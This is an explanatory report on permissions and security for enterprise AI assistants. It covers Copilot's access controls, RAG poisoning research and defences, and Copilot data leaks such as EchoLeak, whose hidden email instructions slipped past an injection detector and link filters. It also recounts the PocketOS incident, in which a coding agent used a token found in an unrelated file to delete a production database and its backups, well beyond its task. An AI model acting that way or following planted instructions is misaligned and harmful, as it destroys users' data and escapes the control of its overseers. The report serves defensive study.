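Copilot applies existing permissions without checking whether they are appropriate. Microsoft tells customers they are responsible for giving the right people access to the right content. For encrypted files, Microsoft also separates the right to view text from the right to extract it. An employee who may only view a file can open it, but Copilot will give her a link instead of a summary.

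| | What Copilot does | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Applies them to each person who asks | Set them correctly and remove old ones |
| Encrypted files | Summarises only for people with both rights | Label the files and assign the rights |
| Sensitive sites | Indexes them automatically | Exclude them from search or limit them to one group |
| Confidential labels | Withholds summaries where a policy covers the label | Write the policy |
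| Added agents | Runs those the customer allows | Review what each one can access |

Policies on labels are part of data loss prevention (DLP), software that stops sensitive material from going where it shouldn't. According to John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, Microsoft acknowledged in February 2026 that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite policies meant to block this. The emails were in the users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the error did not show anyone another person's mail, but it mattered to customers who use labels to keep certain material away from an AI model altogether. They had configured the policies correctly, and only Microsoft could fix the error.

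### Filtering before or after the search

A retrieval system can apply permissions before the search, by looking for matches only among the chunks the employee may read, or after it, by searching everything and then removing forbidden chunks from the best matches. Either way, the model never receives a forbidden chunk, but filtering afterwards can leave it with few chunks or none.

Suppose the company has 100,000 chunks, the employee may read 2% of them, and permission is unrelated to relevance. The ten best matches will contain, on average,

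10 × 0.02 = 0.2

readable chunks. The chance that they contain none at all is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. For roughly four questions in five, the assistant would have no document to answer from, although the employee can read 2,000 chunks and some of them may well contain the answer.

The system could fetch more matches before it filters. It would need to fetch 500 to average ten readable ones, since 500 × 0.02 = 10, but about 46% of searches would produce fewer than ten. To get at least ten in 95% of searches, it would have to fetch about 780. If it filters first, it searches 2,000 chunks and returns the best ten every time.

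Permission and relevance are usually related. An engineer who asks about her own project will mostly match documents that her team can read, so filtering the results afterwards removes few of them. But when an employee asks about redundancy pay, the published policy she needs may rank fortieth, behind dozens of confidential plans. Filtering afterwards therefore tends to work worst on sensitive subjects. It may also leave unusually few results about a possible merger, which could suggest that secret documents about it exist.

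### Research on faster permission checks

Filtering first is hard when the database is large. A vector database typically links each vector to similar ones and follows the links towards the closest matches to a question, which is faster than comparing the question with every vector but only approximate. If an employee may read only 2% of the chunks, most links lead to forbidden ones. The search can pass through these, which takes time, or ignore them and risk stopping before it reaches the best readable match.

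*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) identifies the drawbacks of using one shared index and of using a separate index for each role. Searching a shared index wastes computation on vectors the user may not read and lowers recall, the share of the true best matches that a search finds. Separate indexes avoid this but store a copy of each shared chunk for every role that may read it. With 50 roles and a staff handbook of 1,500 chunks, the company would store 75,000 entries for the handbook alone.

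The paper's method, VEDA, is a compromise. It groups chunks by the exact combination of roles that may read them, so the handbook goes into one block and salary reviews, which both personnel and finance may read, go into another. It then copies or merges blocks within a storage limit that the operator sets. Merging saves space but creates mixed blocks, which some roles may read only in part.

A search begins with the blocks the role may read in full. Once it has ten matches, it can skip any part of a mixed block that cannot contain a closer match than the tenth. In the paper's evaluations, this method handled more queries per second at high recall, and storage stayed close to the limit. *HONEYBEE* (2025) also partitions vector databases by role.

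These methods suit companies with a modest number of stable roles. Twenty roles allow more than a million combinations, though a real company would use only a few of them. SharePoint also lets staff share single files with named colleagues, which creates many more combinations. When someone's access to a document changes, a partitioned index may have to move the document's chunks to another block, whereas a simple filter needs only a change to one list.

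### Permissions that the user and the agent share

An agent with tools needs a tighter limit than the user's permissions. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may request something the operator prohibits, and that an operator may offer tools that a particular user isn't authorised to use. An agent acting for a user should therefore have only the permissions that both the user and the operator have.

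Suppose a payroll manager can read and change everyone's salary, while the staff assistant's own permissions let it read salaries but not change them. The assistant can read any salary when the manager uses it, but only the engineer's own salary when an engineer does. Nobody can use it to change a salary, including an attacker who tricks it during the manager's session. AWS's permission ceilings combine limits in the same way, but they apply to an agent's role rather than to each person it serves.

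Surapani and colleagues also expect authority to shrink, or at least not grow, each time one agent passes work to another. The default AgentCore role let any agent call any other, which violated this rule.

To apply the shared limit, the service that holds the data has to know who is asking. *How to build user authentication into your gen AI app-accessing database* (Du and Chan, 2024) shows how to do this for an invented airline. A passenger logs in and the application receives a signed token. When the model requests a list of the passenger's bookings, the application attaches the token to the request. A separate retrieval service verifies the token, obtains the passenger's identifier and puts it into a query that a programmer wrote in advance.

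The model never receives the identifier and cannot set it. If the model supplied the identifier, text in a web page or an email might cause the model to request another passenger's bookings.

If the retrieval service still connects to the database under an account that can read every booking, a query with a missing condition would return them all. PostgreSQL's row-level security can prevent this. The service stores the passenger's verified identifier in a setting for each request, and a row policy allows only rows that match it. But the service has to clear the setting before it reuses the connection, or the next passenger's query could run under the previous passenger's identity. An attacker who can inject SQL may also be able to change the setting, so this method protects better against programmers' errors than against SQL injection.

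### Over-shared files

In December 2026, a comedy sketch on TikTok showed an employee called Brenda asking Copilot for help with her goals and learning from a restructuring file that she was about to lose her job. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John that the company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells software for controlling agents, but Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks of deploying Copilot. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the software vendor CoreView, which found that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data.

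Copilot arguably doesn't cause the problem, since Brenda could already open the file and might have found it through an ordinary search. Bargury replies that companies built their permission systems for people, who give up after enough dead ends. An over-shared file that one curious employee in a thousand would have found may now appear in answers to people who weren't looking for it, so the same permissions carry more risk.

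Copilot's index reduces one kind of oversharing. According to Microsoft, creating a link that works for the whole company doesn't add the file to the company-wide index. The file enters only the personal indexes of people who open the link. Files shared directly with a group that includes all staff don't have this protection, and the consultancy EPC Group considers these individual files the hardest part of a clean-up.

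Customers can quickly hide a whole site from Copilot's searches. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* explains that this affects only discovery, so Copilot can still summarise a file the user already has open. The setting leaves permissions unchanged. A stronger control, which Microsoft calls restricted access, limits a site to members of one group and overrides earlier permissions and shared links. It is the better choice for a restructuring plan, but on a busy site it may lock out people who need the other files.

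### Stale permissions, caches and the account behind the index

Permissions can be out of date because nobody removed them. An employee who moves from payroll to marketing may keep access to the salary files for years, and even a perfect filter will continue to show them to her. The index can also hold an old copy of the permissions. If a company removes her access at noon but the index updates overnight, the assistant can still use the salary files to answer her questions that afternoon.

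Copilot should pick up changes to ordinary file permissions quickly, since Microsoft says it checks access in real time. Some additional controls are slower. Microsoft says a change to a DLP policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. Hiding a site with more than 500,000 items from discovery can take over a week, according to EPC Group. A company that finds an exposed file on such a site should change the file's permissions first.

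A company that builds its own index can combine the two kinds of filtering by using the copied permissions to narrow the search, then checking the ten chosen chunks against the original documents' current permissions. Ten checks per question add little work. They remove chunks the person may no longer read, but they can't add chunks the search missed because access was granted only recently. The only effect of an out-of-date copy is therefore that an answer may leave out material the person is allowed to read.

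Caching can also bypass the filter. To save money, a company might store answers and reuse them for similar questions. Suppose a personnel director asks what will happen to the Leeds office, and the assistant answers from the restructuring plan. An hour later, an employee in Leeds asks the same thing. If the cache compares only the wording of the questions, it returns the director's answer without running a search or applying the filter. The company can prevent this by reusing answers only between people with identical permissions, or by recording which documents each answer drew on and checking that the next person may read them. The simplest rule is to cache only answers that come from documents everyone can read.

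The remaining weakness is that many RAG systems search the index through one account that can read every chunk. The indexing program has to read every document, but the search program relies on the application to add a filter condition to each search. An attacker who can send commands under the search account, as CodeWall says it could at McKinsey, can leave the condition out. A database that applies row-level security to that account offers better protection. Copilot's company-wide index also contains far more than any employee may see, so customers depend on Microsoft to run the filter correctly.

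### EchoLeak: a leak with every permission in order

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to steal a company's data through Copilot by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker had no account at the company and could not question Copilot. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded like a request to the person receiving it so that Microsoft's prompt injection detector would miss them.

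Later, the recipient asked Copilot an ordinary question about confidential work. Copilot retrieved the relevant internal files and the email. The model followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the recipient's software automatically tried to load the image, it sent the details to the attacker. Microsoft had designed Copilot to remove outside links and to load images only from approved domains. The attacker avoided the link filter by using a different link format, and avoided the domain restriction by sending the request through a Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain.

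Every read-permission check gave the correct result, since the employee was entitled to open the files and the email was in the employee's own inbox. Copilot was a confused deputy that misused the employee's authority without exceeding it. Limiting Copilot to the permissions it shared with the employee would not have helped, because both were allowed to read everything involved. The attack had all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and permission-aware retrieval removes none of them.

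Reddy and Gujral say Copilot breached least privilege when it retrieved the outside email alongside internal files. That stretches the principle somewhat, since an employee asking about a client's project may need that client's email. Keeping outside text apart from internal documents, as they propose, would still have blocked the attack, though they concede that Copilot would then ignore some relevant information. They report that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict the use of outside communications in certain contexts. They also suggest labelling outside text so that the model treats it only as data, which has the same limits as Supabase's warnings around query results.

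EchoLeak could expose only what the employee could read, so an attacker could take less from a company that had restricted access to its over-shared files. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

### New ways out in 2026

Researchers found more leaks of this kind in Copilot in 2026. *SearchLeak* (Varonis, 2026) describes a flaw that required the victim to click one link. The Next Web notes that tools that look for suspicious links were unlikely to catch it, because it led to a genuine Microsoft address. In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks that, like EchoLeak, began with an email and needed no click. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how each attack got the data out.

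| Attack | How the instructions arrived | How the data left |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | An image that a Teams service fetched |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | A link that the victim clicked | Through two older kinds of web flaw |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Email | An image that Microsoft's Bing service fetched |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Email | A link in a document that Copilot had created |
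| ReLeak, December 2026 | Email | Code that Copilot ran in a supposedly isolated environment |

Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which in September 2025 bought Aim Security, the company that discovered EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in concluding that "too little progress has been made". Its findings support a narrower claim, that after Microsoft closed the route EchoLeak used to get data out, the same team found others in features that let Copilot write files and run code. Microsoft patched the three ReLeak flaws between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and Cato knows of no affected customers.

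Customers could not have closed these exits with SharePoint permissions, because the data left through Microsoft's own services. They can reduce what each employee can read. Keeping hostile text out is harder, because an inbox is in effect a knowledge base that any stranger can add to by sending an email.

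## Poisoning experiments: who may add documents to a knowledge base

The emails in the Copilot attacks contained instructions. A planted document can also mislead an assistant just by stating a false fact, because the model treats retrieved chunks as evidence. Read permissions don't prevent this, since every employee may be allowed to open the planted document. Protection depends on who can add documents and how those documents are handled before the assistant can find them.

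### How PoisonedRAG works

Most research on this problem starts from an experiment in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which was presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. An attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few texts to the knowledge base. The attacker can't read the other documents or use the assistant's model. The search must retrieve each planted text for the chosen question, and the model must give the chosen answer after reading it.

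In the paper's example, the attacker wants a system to answer "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. The attacker asks a language model for a short passage saying that Cook has left Apple to lead OpenAI, and tests whether a model that reads it gives his name. The attacker then puts the question itself in front of the passage. The search favors text similar to the question, so this makes the planted passage rank highly.

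The researchers tested 100 questions from each of three public collections. They planted five texts per question, and the search passed the five best matches to the model. The table gives the share of questions for which Google's PaLM 2 model gave the attacker's answer.

| Collection | Texts in the knowledge base | Question alone planted | False passage alone planted | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
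| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 3% | 69% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 6% | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 2% | 57% | 91% |

The planted text combines the question, which makes it easy to find, with a passage containing false information. The passage alone often misleads the model, but in two of the collections the search frequently missed it. Across eight models, the combined text succeeded for 88% to 99% of questions. A large knowledge base gives little protection, because a planted text only has to outrank documents on the same subject. The attack worked about as well on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

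Spot checks are unlikely to reveal the attack. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 unrelated questions, the search retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

### What later tests found

Five planted texts can fill all five places in the search results, so PaLM 2 often received no other text. When Zou and colleagues had the search return 50 texts, about a tenth of them planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. Later researchers mostly gave the attacker a single text per question. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ToxicRAG* that, with one text, the original method succeeded for only 22% to 46% of questions. Their own text, written as news that an accepted answer had changed, succeeded for 61% to 91%.

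The higher figures come from a test that was very easy for the attacker. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues planted 100 false texts in an index with at most 127 genuine ones, so nearly half the texts were false. On MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, the attack succeeded 61% to 63% of the time, which is probably a better guide to real knowledge bases. All four models they tested were small.

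Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tested larger and newer models with one planted text of at most 100 words. Their own attack names the correct answer and explains it away as a common mistake. These are the success rates on Natural Questions:

| Model | Plain false claim | Direct instruction | False update | Denial of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 50% | 77% | 89% |
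| GPT-4o | 33% | 41% | 44% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 92% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 54% | 76% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 34% | 60% | 60% |

GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against all four attacks, so a company can't assume that a newer model will be safer.

These percentages may be too high because the researchers counted any answer that contained the false one, even if it mentioned the false claim only to reject it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) measured the difference on HotpotQA with a small Llama model. Word matching counted 60 successes in 100, but a second model used as a judge found only 35 answers that endorsed the claim. With TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious passages, word matching still counted 60 and the judge found 11. Telling the model to be wary of unreliable evidence raised the judge's count from 35 to 61.

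Laboratory attacks may also work less well against ordinary company systems. *Confundo* (2026) points out that ingestion cuts documents into pieces, which can separate the parts of a planted text, and that people phrase the same question in many ways. It presents an attack designed to work better under both conditions.

Defences that act after retrieval vary in how well they work. AstuteRAG has the model compare the retrieved text with its own knowledge. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' test, it cut the denial attack's success rate from 69% to 8% on GPT-5.2, but only from 79% to 68% on GPT-5-mini. It should also help less in a staff assistant, because a model has no knowledge of its own about one company's leave policy. RobustRAG gets answers from separate groups of passages and takes a vote, which lowered the attack's success rate to 15% on GPT-5.2 and 12% on GPT-5-mini. Voting requires several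 passages that contain the right answer, and a company may have only one current leave policy.

*ShieldRAG* (2026) looks for further evidence on each candidate answer before choosing one. It has been tested against attackers who know about its filter, but not yet against attackers who also plant false evidence for the follow-up searches. *Architecture Matters* (2026) found that one kind of attack succeeded about 44% of the time against a system in which an agent runs its own searches, and about 24% of the time against a slower design, which typically took 79.5 seconds to answer, seven times as long.

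### Who can write to a real knowledge base

All these experiments start with the planted text already in the knowledge base. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a real system would let an attacker put it there. Whether it would depends largely on the kind of knowledge base.

| Knowledge base | Who can add text | Main obstacle for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Curated library | A few editors | Someone reads each entry |
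| Shared drive | Most employees | Getting an employee's account |
| Support-ticket archive | Any customer | Matching the questions that staff ask |
| Web crawl | Anyone with a website | Competing pages on the subject |

A curated library is the hardest kind of knowledge base to plant a document in, but it is often small, so one false entry can have a large effect. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), a single planted rule made up 1.6% of the knowledge base, which implies a total of about 60 rules. The search retrieved the planted rule for roughly 85% of prompts.

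On a shared drive, the attacker would be a dishonest employee or someone with an employee's password, but honest mistakes are probably far more common. *Architecture Matters* describes outdated files and conflicting policy versions as the realistic threat for most companies, and the agent that ran its own searches looked like the most practical choice against them. An access rule that catches only deliberate attacks would therefore miss many of the causes of a staff assistant's wrong answers.

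Thomas Germain of the BBC tested poisoning on the open web. According to the news site Newser, Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on a personal website that named Germain the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and two Google products repeated the claim, while Anthropic's Claude did not. This was easier than changing an answer to a well-documented question, because no genuine pages contradicted the claim. But many commercial questions, such as which small supplier is best, have equally little written about them.

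### When customers' text enters the knowledge base

A support-ticket archive needs more care than a shared drive because its purpose is to accept text from strangers. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Park describes two attacks on an agent connected to a database. Park gives no success rates, so the report shows that these attacks are possible but not how often they work.

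In stored prompt injection, a customer hides instructions in a field such as feedback or delivery notes. Weeks later, a service representative asks the assistant for that customer's purchases. The model reads the record to summarise it, follows the hidden instructions, and sends colleagues an email that imitates an IT department notice and links to a malicious site. As in the Supabase demonstration, the customer never uses the agent. Read-only access to the database would not prevent this, because the assistant does the damage through the email tool, which it doesn't need to summarise purchases.

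A poisoned entry in a vector store can affect answers until somebody removes it. Park's example system keeps a searchable store of titles and their contents. When a customer submits a post with a new title, the system automatically computes a vector for the title and saves it with the text. When anyone later asks about a similar title, the system adds the customer's text to the model's input. Park recommends cleaning inputs, detecting hostile intent and controlling access strictly. The more basic mistake is that the system puts a customer's post straight into the store it uses to answer other people's questions.

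### Separating ingestion from answering

The answering service only needs to search the knowledge base, so it gets read-only access to the live chunks. Then neither an attacker who injects SQL through the chat application nor a model tricked by a hostile ticket can add or alter a chunk. If the assistant saves new knowledge from conversations, it should send that knowledge through ingestion like any other document. Otherwise one user's text can persist into other users' answers, as it did in the AgentCore memories that wildcard roles left open.

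Ingestion runs under its own service account, and ideally under one account per source. If a company imports both personnel policies and customer tickets through one account, a flaw in the program that opens ticket attachments could let a customer add a chunk labelled as personnel policy. With separate accounts, the ticket importer can add only tickets, and the database, rather than the importer, sets the label according to the account that connects.

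New chunks go first to a staging area that the answering service can't search. After a check, a publishing account moves them to the live index, which the importers don't have permission to do. Duties are divided the same way for prompts, and an edited file likewise needs a new approval.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, measured the effect of staging. They added six planted texts to a collection of 600 online posts while the checking program was running behind. With no checks, searches returned planted texts 49 times in a typical run. Publishing first and checking afterwards reduced this to 34. When documents were also hidden automatically after one second unless they had passed, it fell to 7. Checking before publication reduced it to zero.

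The result of zero depends on a check that is always right. Xu and colleagues also built a real detector, which caught 125 of 128 planted texts of the kind it was designed to catch, but only 4 of 64 that used a different disguise. It also wrongly refused 65 of 320 clean items. Staging allows time for a check, but an attacker who knows how the check works may still get past it.

### Recording sources and removing what they added

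When a company discovers a wrong answer, it has to find the chunk that caused it and everything else the same attacker added. Each chunk therefore needs a record of its source, document, version and ingestion batch. The importers should not be able to edit these records, since an attacker who controlled an importer could attribute the chunks to another source.

If the application saves the identifiers of the chunks behind each answer, an investigator has a short list of texts to check. Like saved prompt versions, the identifiers also show which past answers need correcting. Without such a log, an investigator can use methods like RAGOrigin, from *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), which usually narrows a whole knowledge base to a few dozen candidate texts before scoring each one. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) instead repeats the search for the affected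 question, removing suspicious texts until none remain among the top results. Both methods need someone to report a wrong answer first.

In Xu and colleagues' test, removing everything from the compromised source eliminated all the planted texts, but with about 83% collateral removal of clean material. Removing only the affected batch reduced the collateral to about 43%, and using exact records for each item reduced it to zero. How much to remove depends on what the company knows. If a thief had an editor's password for a month, removing only the one chunk somebody noticed would probably leave other planted chunks behind.

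Hiding chunks from searches is quicker than deleting them, so the company should do that first. Xu and colleagues warn that old copies can survive in backups. The company therefore has to keep a list of what it has withdrawn and apply the list whenever it restores or rebuilds the index.

### Why a trusted author still gets through

| Attack | What the rules do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection through the chat application | Block changes to chunks | The attacker may read chunks |
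| A customer's ticket posing as policy | Label it as a ticket, whatever it claims | The model may still believe it |
| A stranger's upload with false facts | Hold it in staging | A new disguise may pass the check |
| An authorised author's false document | Record the author and allow removal | Wrong answers until someone notices |
| A compromised source system | Allow removal of all it supplied | Wrong answers until someone notices |

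If an authorised author changes 16 weeks of leave to 12 in a policy, the change looks like any other update. *RAGShield* (2026), which covers altered numbers in government documents, uses signatures to keep out files from outsiders but acknowledges that an insider with valid credentials defeats them. A reviewer from the same department is most likely to notice a wrong number, but has to check it against a source other than the document itself.

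A compromised source system causes the same problem on a larger scale. If an intruder edits the personnel department's own site, the importer copies the edits and labels them correctly. The importer's narrow permissions do not prevent this, because copying from that site is what it is meant to do.

*RAGShield* therefore also compares claims across sources. If a fact has k independent sources, the method tolerates ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋ compromised ones, which is (k − 1)/2 rounded down, so with five sources it tolerates two. The company has only one source for its leave policy, so the method tolerates none. Copies of the policy in other folders don't count as independent sources because they all come from the same place.

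Source labels can at least keep a compromise from spreading. The company could restrict answers about leave to chunks from the personnel department, so that a ticket or a stray file on the shared drive can't compete with the official policy. But someone has to decide which sources are authoritative for each subject, and the assistant will miss useful documents from other sources.

### The cost in freshness and review

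Automated checks add little delay. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, checking first delayed clean documents by 0.62 seconds normally and 6.3 seconds when the checker was behind, compared with 0.003 seconds for immediate publication. Few staff would notice six seconds, but the delay matters more for a system that answers questions about live events. The automatic deadline is a reasonable compromise there, although it can remove clean documents too. When the checker was behind, all six tracked clean documents expired before it reached them, and those that came back had typically been missing for about five seconds.

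Human review takes much more time. If employees change 400 documents a day on the shared drive and each takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 33 hours of review a day, or four full-time reviewers. Reviewers with that load would soon approve documents without reading them. An automated check as error-prone as Xu and colleagues' detector would still refuse about 80 of the 400 documents if all were clean, and somebody would have to review those.

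So human review makes sense where a false document would do the most harm and changes are rare. The personnel department might update its leave policy twice a year, and a second person can easily read both updates. Files on the shared drive can go through automated checks alone, as long as the assistant shows where its answers came from and prefers official sources. Customers' tickets can go in a separate index that only the support assistant searches.

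A slow review queue also delays corrections, so the assistant can keep misleading people with a mistaken policy after the company has fixed it. Editors should therefore be able to hide a document from the assistant immediately, without approval, as with an emergency rollback of a prompt. An attacker could abuse this permission by hiding the genuine policy so that the assistant finds only a planted one. The system should notify the person responsible for the document whenever someone hides it, and let them restore it.

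## PocketOS: a token for managing domains that could delete a production database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. Nobody had attacked the company or tricked the agent. The deletion was an accident, and Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for least privilege was to limit the damage from accidents and errors.

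*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment that imitates the live system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a service's data, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also had permission to delete storage. One request deleted the production volume and its backups, which Crane says took nine seconds.

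The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. Crane restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

The deletion happened on the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026. Crane posted about it the next day, and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also gives 24 April. Some reports give the wrong date. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) has "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

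### What the agent's explanation can show

Railway confirms the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reproduces the same request and says that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Only Crane describes the token's purpose and the file that held it.

The most quoted evidence is the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had broken every principle it was given. Commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News objected that a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation, which may not describe what caused the action. The agent's explanation of why it acted is much weaker evidence than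 its account of what it did, which is worth checking against the commands recorded in the conversation.

The confession also overstates the breach of one rule. The rule it quotes banned destructive *git* commands, which act on a program's version history, and deleting a volume is not a git command. Crane says PocketOS also had its own safety rules. But anyone writing such rules has to foresee each harmful action, whereas a narrow token allows only the actions someone has granted.

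### A token with more power than its job

Crane says every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that this one covered the whole account and the page for creating it didn't make the choice of scope obvious. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token can do anything its owner can do, a workspace token works in only one workspace, and a project token works in only one environment of one project.

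Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" is only partly true. Railway's documentation describes no way to limit these tokens to particular operations. If PocketOS had used a project token to manage its production domains, that token could probably still have deleted the production volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only add and remove domains.

Other hosts offer tokens limited to specific actions. DigitalOcean (2024) introduced tokens for actions such as updating a firewall. Previously, its customers could choose only between read access and full access to everything. Qovery (2026) introduced similar tokens in August with AI agents in mind, explaining that a role allowed to modify an environment can often delete it too.

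### A token the agent could find

Even a token with full permissions would have done no harm if the agent had been unable to read it. But coding agents search files as part of their work, and developers often leave credentials in those files. A Hacker News commenter ran Anthropic's Claude Code with access to only some folders, then asked it to find its own API key. It found the key within a couple of minutes by searching for the characters that such keys start with.

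Like the login tokens in Bain's activity log, the stray token gave extra access to anyone who could read it. PocketOS could have run the agent in an isolated environment that held only the files for the task, with a separate credential for staging. Abdelwahab describes the token as long-lived, but changing a domain takes minutes. A token that expired after an hour would have lasted long enough for that task and would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it.

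Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, where the user signs in through a browser, chooses which projects to share and leaves no token on disk. Abdelwahab claims that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that holds at most for requests that go through the server. An agent that can also run commands and read files could use an old token instead, as the PocketOS agent did to bypass the safeguards in Railway's dashboard.

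### No boundary between test and production

The agent's task concerned staging, but its request reached production. The account token covered both, so Railway had no reason to refuse.

The agent may also have confused staging and production because of how Railway organises storage. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from its "instance" in a particular environment, but its deletion example removes the volume itself. This explanation fits the agent's remark about a shared volume, though neither Crane nor Railway has confirmed it. If it is right, a token for staging might not have been enough protection, because the staging and production instances belonged to the same volume.

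A separate Railway account for staging, with its own volumes and invented data, would have been safer. If the agent's credentials had worked only for that account, a wrong identifier would have produced an error. The agent could still have destroyed the staging database, but a developer can rebuild that.

The drawback of this separation is that a test environment drifts away from the live one and problems appear only in production. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, prefers to let agents work on fresh copies of production with the personal data altered. He said in *Railway*, from the podcast Latent Space, that it is "not a matter of if, but when" an agent will delete the database if a company lets it work on production without safe ways to copy volumes.

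### Why a delay works better than a confirmation

Crane complains that Railway's API did not require confirmation. A simple "are you sure?" prompt would have added little protection. Several commenters on Hacker News pointed out that the agent would just have answered yes, and that an agent faced with a two-step deletion would have looked up the second step.

Confirmation helps if it goes to someone the agent can't impersonate. Crane suggests confirming by text message or email, which would provide segregation of duties because the program that requests a deletion could not approve it. But companies also automate deletions on purpose, such as clearing away old test systems, and a person would then have to approve each one.

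A delay avoids that problem because it works whatever the caller believed, provided that the caller's token can't also shorten it. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so customers could restore them, but the older API route the agent used removed them immediately. With the same delay on the API, Crane could have undone the deletion in minutes.

It depends on someone noticing in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a 48-hour period that starts on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen.

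### Backups in the same volume

PocketOS's backups disappeared with the data because Railway attaches backups to the volume they protect. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. About a year before PocketOS lost its data, tlonny raised this danger on Railway's forum in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. tlonny often wiped test volumes and feared wiping the live one by mistake.

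Such backups help when a faulty program corrupts some records, but not when the volume itself is lost. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* now says that only a separate export of the database, kept offsite, survives the deletion of a volume or project. A daily export would have limited PocketOS's loss to about a day of bookings instead of three months.

The export also needs its own credential. Railway's guide suggests a scheduled program that uploads the file to a storage bucket. Its example creates the bucket in the same project, though the guide also allows storage outside Railway. A token for the whole account might be able to delete a Railway bucket too, so it is safer to use a different provider, with a credential that can add new files but not delete or overwrite old ones. The guide recommends regular practice restores, which would have shown PocketOS how old its newest usable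 copy was.

### The recovery and what Railway changed

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, although it had its own offsite copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper making contact. According to a Railway spokesperson in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought a colleague was already handling the request.

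The permanent loss was therefore much smaller than Crane first feared. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. But PocketOS hadn't planned on these copies, and Railway's guide doesn't tell customers to rely on them.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API would now also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab says Railway also delayed the deletion of the volumes' backups and promised to make each token's scope clearer.

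Two gaps remained after these repairs. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported losing a database volume on 7 May. Someone replied that Railway emails a restoration link for a deleted volume but treats a wiped one differently. Tokens also remain broad. In August, dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, asked for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data. The accepted answer was that Railway has none, and that dimau should instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive.

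### Why instructions are not a permission boundary

PocketOS already had written instructions. Crane also said on X that the agent was in plan mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan. If so, either the mode did not technically block the request or the block failed. Crane wrote in the post that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team had acknowledged a critical bug in enforcing the mode. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about the deletion, so the cause remains unknown.

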